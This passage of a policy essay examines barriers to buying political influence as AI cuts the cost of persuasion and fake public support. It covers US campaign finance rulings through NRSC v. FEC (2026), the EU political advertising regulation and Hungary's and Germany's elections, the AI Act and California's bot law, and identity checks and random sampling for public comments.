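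Their principle also helps explain what is wrong with fake public support. Forging a letter in a stranger's name is wrong even if the forger is unpaid, so payment isn't the problem. Paying a real person to send a letter they agree with seems to pass their test, unless the official doesn't know about the payment and concludes that the writer cared enough to write unprompted. The harm then comes from concealing the payment, which is a stronger argument for making sponsors identify themselves than for banning such payments.

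### Barriers of law and barriers of cost

No law ever stopped a company from having a private conversation with every voter in Ohio, but no company could find or afford enough willing callers. That barrier, which some people now miss, disappears when the cost of the conversations does. Nobody designed it, and it kept out poor groups as well as tobacco companies.

Vote-buying is different because it is still a crime for both buyer and seller, even though a buyer can now reach a million voters with a text message. The secret ballot probably protects voters at least as much as the criminal law does. Before American states adopted it, mostly from the late 1880s, the parties printed their own ballots, and a buyer could watch the seller hand one in. Once people marked their ballots in private, buyers could no longer check how the sellers had voted. A better chatbot doesn't give buyers a way to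 check, although a phone camera in the voting booth might.

Manne's first-come, first-served rule had a similar advantage because it kept donors from choosing which judges attended. Procedures like these work by denying the buyer information or choice, and cheaper tools don't make them less effective against a rich buyer.

A ban that nobody enforces deters people only through the small risk of getting caught, and AI can reduce that risk by making the responsible person harder to trace. Officials who wanted to restore the old obstacles could not rely on long, tedious forms, which used to discourage people who didn't care much, because software can fill them in within seconds. They would have to charge money or require attendance, and either would deter poor people first.

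### American limits on political money

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court treated limits on political money as limits on speech. It allowed Congress to cap contributions to candidates but struck down caps on independent spending. The Court accepted only preventing corruption, or the appearance of it, as a strong enough reason for restrictions. Burke notes in *The Concept of Corruption in Campaign Finance Law* that the Court rejected other aims, including making citizens' influence over elections more equal. Walzer's reason for keeping money out of politics therefore carries almost no weight in American campaign finance law unless the money amounts to something like a bribe.

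Later rulings removed more of the limits. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) traces these rulings from *Citizens United* in 2010, which let corporations spend without limit on elections. In 2011 the Court rejected an Arizona scheme that gave public money to candidates with less funding so they could say more, even though it didn't restrict what their rich opponents could say. In 2014 the Court struck down a cap on one donor's total giving.

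On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that political parties may spend as much as they like in coordination with their candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts limits only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts. In 2001 it had also accepted them as a way to prevent donors from having undue influence on officeholders' judgement, but it has since abandoned that reason. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reports that the dissent warned of "untold harm" to the political system.

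Several barriers survived. Donors still face limits on what they give to candidates and parties, and money given to a party but meant for a particular candidate counts towards the donor's limit for that candidate. *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, adds that the limits on corporate PACs' contributions stand, and predicts that campaign spending power will shift towards the national parties. In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate $3,500 per election but give a national party committee $44,300 a year, nearly thirteen times as much. A party can now use such gifts to pay the full cost of a chatbot that talks to voters in a candidate's voice, from a script the candidate helped to write.

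American law thus prohibits buying an official's decision and restricts gifts that might influence one, but it hardly limits spending to influence public opinion. Someone who spends $50 million on AI conversations with voters without consulting any candidate hasn't given an official anything, so the surviving limits don't apply.

It is hard to say how much good the limits did. The Republicans who challenged the party limits said there was no evidence that those limits had prevented corruption. This is a reasonable complaint, though there would also be little corruption to find if the limits had worked. More broadly, Issacharoff and Karlan (1999) argued in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* that reform can only channel the desire for political power into new forms. Super PACs fit that description well. Bourdieu had similarly written that when the law hinders families from passing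 on wealth openly, they rely more on passing on education and other less visible advantages.

But Bourdieu also thought the hidden route was less efficient, and the same is true of campaign money. Near an election, American broadcasters have to charge candidates their lowest rate, but they can charge super PACs whatever they like, so a donor who has to go through a super PAC gets less airtime for the same money. A barrier that people can get around can still be worth having if they lose enough by going around it. The worry is that AI could make the indirect route nearly as cheap as the direct one.

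Laws requiring sponsors to identify themselves have fared much better in court than limits on their spending. The 2026 majority cited disclosure as one reason the party limits were unnecessary. A law requiring groups to say who paid for an AI campaign would therefore have a much better chance than one capping the campaign's size. It would only stop sponsors from buying the appearance of independence, and some donors would lose their anonymity, which can seriously harm them. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because people already identified as members had lost jobs and faced threats.

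### Europe's accidental ban on political advertisements

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, was meant to make that advertising more transparent. It requires advertisements to identify their sponsors and restricts the use of personal data to decide who sees them. Google and Meta considered the rules unworkable and stopped selling political advertising in the EU. Their withdrawal greatly reduced the amount of political advertising and made the law work almost like a ban on buying political attention on several of the largest platforms.

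Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was an early test of the shutdown of online political advertising. The ruling party, Fidesz, had far more money than its rivals and relied heavily on online advertising, so EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* predicted that it would suffer most. Fidesz had spent €5.4 million on political advertising during the 2024 European elections, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). UTS also reports that journalists at Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, thought the shutdown did more good than harm because it badly disrupted the party's propaganda.

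*Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief for the European Commission by the Berlin civil liberties group Liberties, is more pessimistic. It concludes that the bans pushed paid influence into less visible forms. One pro-government group spent at least €200,000 on 183 political advertisements on Meta's services in the months after the ban. Meta eventually classified 84 per cent of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences, and the group kept resubmitting them with small changes. Pages that looked like local news sites promoted the justice minister in his constituency. Other pages posed as opposition supporters and backed minor opposition candidates against his main challenger, though the minor parties denied any connection.

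One Facebook profile, with an invented name and a photograph of a Russian businessman, appeared on 30 March. Within days it had run at least 34 advertisements, which cost about €5,000 and reached 6.8 million users. Hungary has fewer than ten million people, so that figure may count some of them more than once. The advertisements still cost only about 74 cents per thousand views, which is very low. Rivals who obeyed the ban had perhaps stopped bidding for the space, which would have made it cheaper for anyone who broke the ban.

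Liberties concludes that the bans didn't reduce online attempts to influence voters. It has good evidence, largely from press investigations, that paid influence became more hidden, but it can't establish that the total stayed the same, because nobody measured all paid influence before and after the bans. The €200,000 is much less than the €5.4 million, but it covers only one group. Lakmusz and Liberties could both be right, since Fidesz may have bought less attention and hidden its purchases more carefully. Hungary also had no working authority to enforce the EU regulation against sponsors during the campaign, so the election is a poor guide to how well an enforced rule would work.

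Better enforcement won't be easy. Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou searched the advertising libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of candidates and parties in Cyprus' 2026 parliamentary election. They report in Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* that platforms were still selling election advertisements and that detection methods were "not there yet". Liberties adds that AI-made videos can carry a clear electoral message in forms less likely to trigger the platforms' filters. AI also makes it cheaper to produce slightly altered versions of a blocked advertisement, which get it past a filter on the third or fourth attempt.

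In Germany, the end of paid political advertising may have helped the far-right AfD, which had spent little on it. Political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election, and the AfD accounted for 2.75 per cent of that, or roughly €385,000. The Greens spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* argues that the change took a tool away from the centrist parties but left untouched the recommendation algorithms and influencers that suit the AfD. It says this probably helped shape the result of the 2026 election in Saxony-Anhalt, but doesn't claim that it decided the election.

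Even that may be too strong. The AfD had already doubled its national vote in 2025, when its opponents could still buy as many advertisements as they liked. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that parties that advertise more also win more votes, but says this is not because advertising is so powerful, since research finds its effects are relatively small. If the advertisements did little for the centrist parties, losing them did little harm. But a ban on spending does increase the relative influence of whoever already has an audience, whether that is an old family or a party whose posts spread well without paid promotion. Critics make the same point about inherited status.

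The ban clearly restricts speech. Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* explains that Meta's version covers social issues as well as elections, so charities lost a way of campaigning on which they had spent millions of euros a year. Unpaid posts are a poor replacement, because a local politician in Paris can't stop the algorithm from showing their posts to people in Perpignan. A charity with a million followers can manage without advertisements, but a new one that nobody follows has lost its easiest way to find supporters.

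### Rules aimed at the AI itself

The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as high-risk. This class leaves out tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, several months after France's next presidential election.

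There is no evidence yet of what the rule achieves. Even when it applies, it won't stop a rich buyer from getting a persuasive chatbot if the supplier has done the paperwork. The expense of complying will matter more to small suppliers than to large ones, which may leave small campaigns with fewer products to choose from. A general-purpose chatbot will probably fall outside the rule if its maker doesn't intend it to influence votes. A food company's campaign to make an additive seem normal will probably fall outside it too, because the campaign has nothing to do with voting.

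Since 2019, California's bot disclosure law has prohibited people from using a bot that pretends to be human to win a sale or influence a vote, but they may use one if they clearly disclose that it is a bot. The law stops them from paying for a bot that people will mistake for a human. It does little to protect opinions, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it disclosed that it was a bot. The law's main effect is to reduce some of the goodwill toward campaigns that obey it.

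Disclosure would be more useful where officials or journalists are counting people. Forty accounts labeled as bots can't pass for forty citizens. But anyone who wants to fake a crowd will leave the label off, and platforms can catch them only by finding out which accounts belong to real people. Labeling is a very small burden on honest speakers, but enforcing it against dishonest ones could reduce everyone's anonymity. A sensible law would also base the label on who sends a message, not who drafted it. Otherwise a tenant who asked a chatbot to tidy up a genuine complaint would have to label it as if it came from a bot.

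### Identity checks and random samples

Identity checks stop buyers from inventing supporters, which is the cheapest way to get them. If the agency confirms each comment with the person named, the checks also stop buyers from using names from a stolen database. But they don't stop a buyer from paying real people. If people charged $5 each to lend their names, the 8.5 million comments that the broadband industry's campaign submitted in 2017 would have cost $42.5 million instead of $4.2 million, which might have deterred the sponsors. But the roughly 16,500 responses that would have produced a tie in the British vaping consultation would have cost about $82,500, which is still cheap for a company with a product at stake.

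Losing anonymity hurts people with something to fear, such as an employee who wants to comment on their own factory's emissions. In 1995 the US Supreme Court upheld the right of Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman, to hand out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An agency could avoid part of the problem by having an independent body check identities and issue each person a code that works once per consultation. The agency would then know that a comment came from a real person without knowing which one. The independent body would know, though, so the employee would have to trust it.

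Agencies needn't apply checks to every proceeding. Marcum and Paine count 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 American rulemaking proceedings, an average of about 317 each, and proceedings rarely attract 100,000 or more. Agencies could leave ordinary proceedings open to anyone and keep the checks for the few where people are likely to cite the number of comments as an argument. Agencies would need to coordinate somewhat, because several, including the telecoms regulator that received the fake comments in 2017, run their own comment systems. American practice may soon change, since in October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process public comments.

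An agency can also check a random sample of the comments it has received. If the supposed senders of 400 comments answer, officials can estimate the share of fakes to within about 5 percentage points, whether the total is 20,000 or 20 million. They could then judge whether the count means anything, with far less work than checking everyone. But people may not answer. Staff in Southern California received only five replies, and a response that small mainly shows that officials need a better way to reach people, such as telephone calls or letters to a home address.

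Instead of counting comments, an agency can ask a random sample of the public. This works for much the same reason as the secret ballot. A buyer doesn't know whom the agency will pick, so the only reliable way to change the result is to change opinion across the whole population. In a region with ten million adults, moving a poll by 5 points means persuading 500,000 people. At $7 to $74 each, the range from Chen and colleagues' figures, that would cost between $3.5 million and $37 million, assuming enough people would listen. Faking 20,000 letters at the 2017 price would cost under $10,000.

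Sampling leaves everyone free to speak, but people no longer gain influence by turning up. Someone who lives beside the plant has the same tiny chance of selection as someone forty miles away. An agency can give the people it selects briefings and time to discuss the question, but whoever writes the briefings gains influence, and a rich lobby will try to write them. Open comments remain the better source of facts and objections that officials hadn't thought of. If officials used comments to find arguments and samples to measure support, a sponsor would gain very little by faking a crowd of commenters. The sponsor could still advertise heavily just before the poll, so that the effect had no time to fade, and for that reason the agency should not announce the date.
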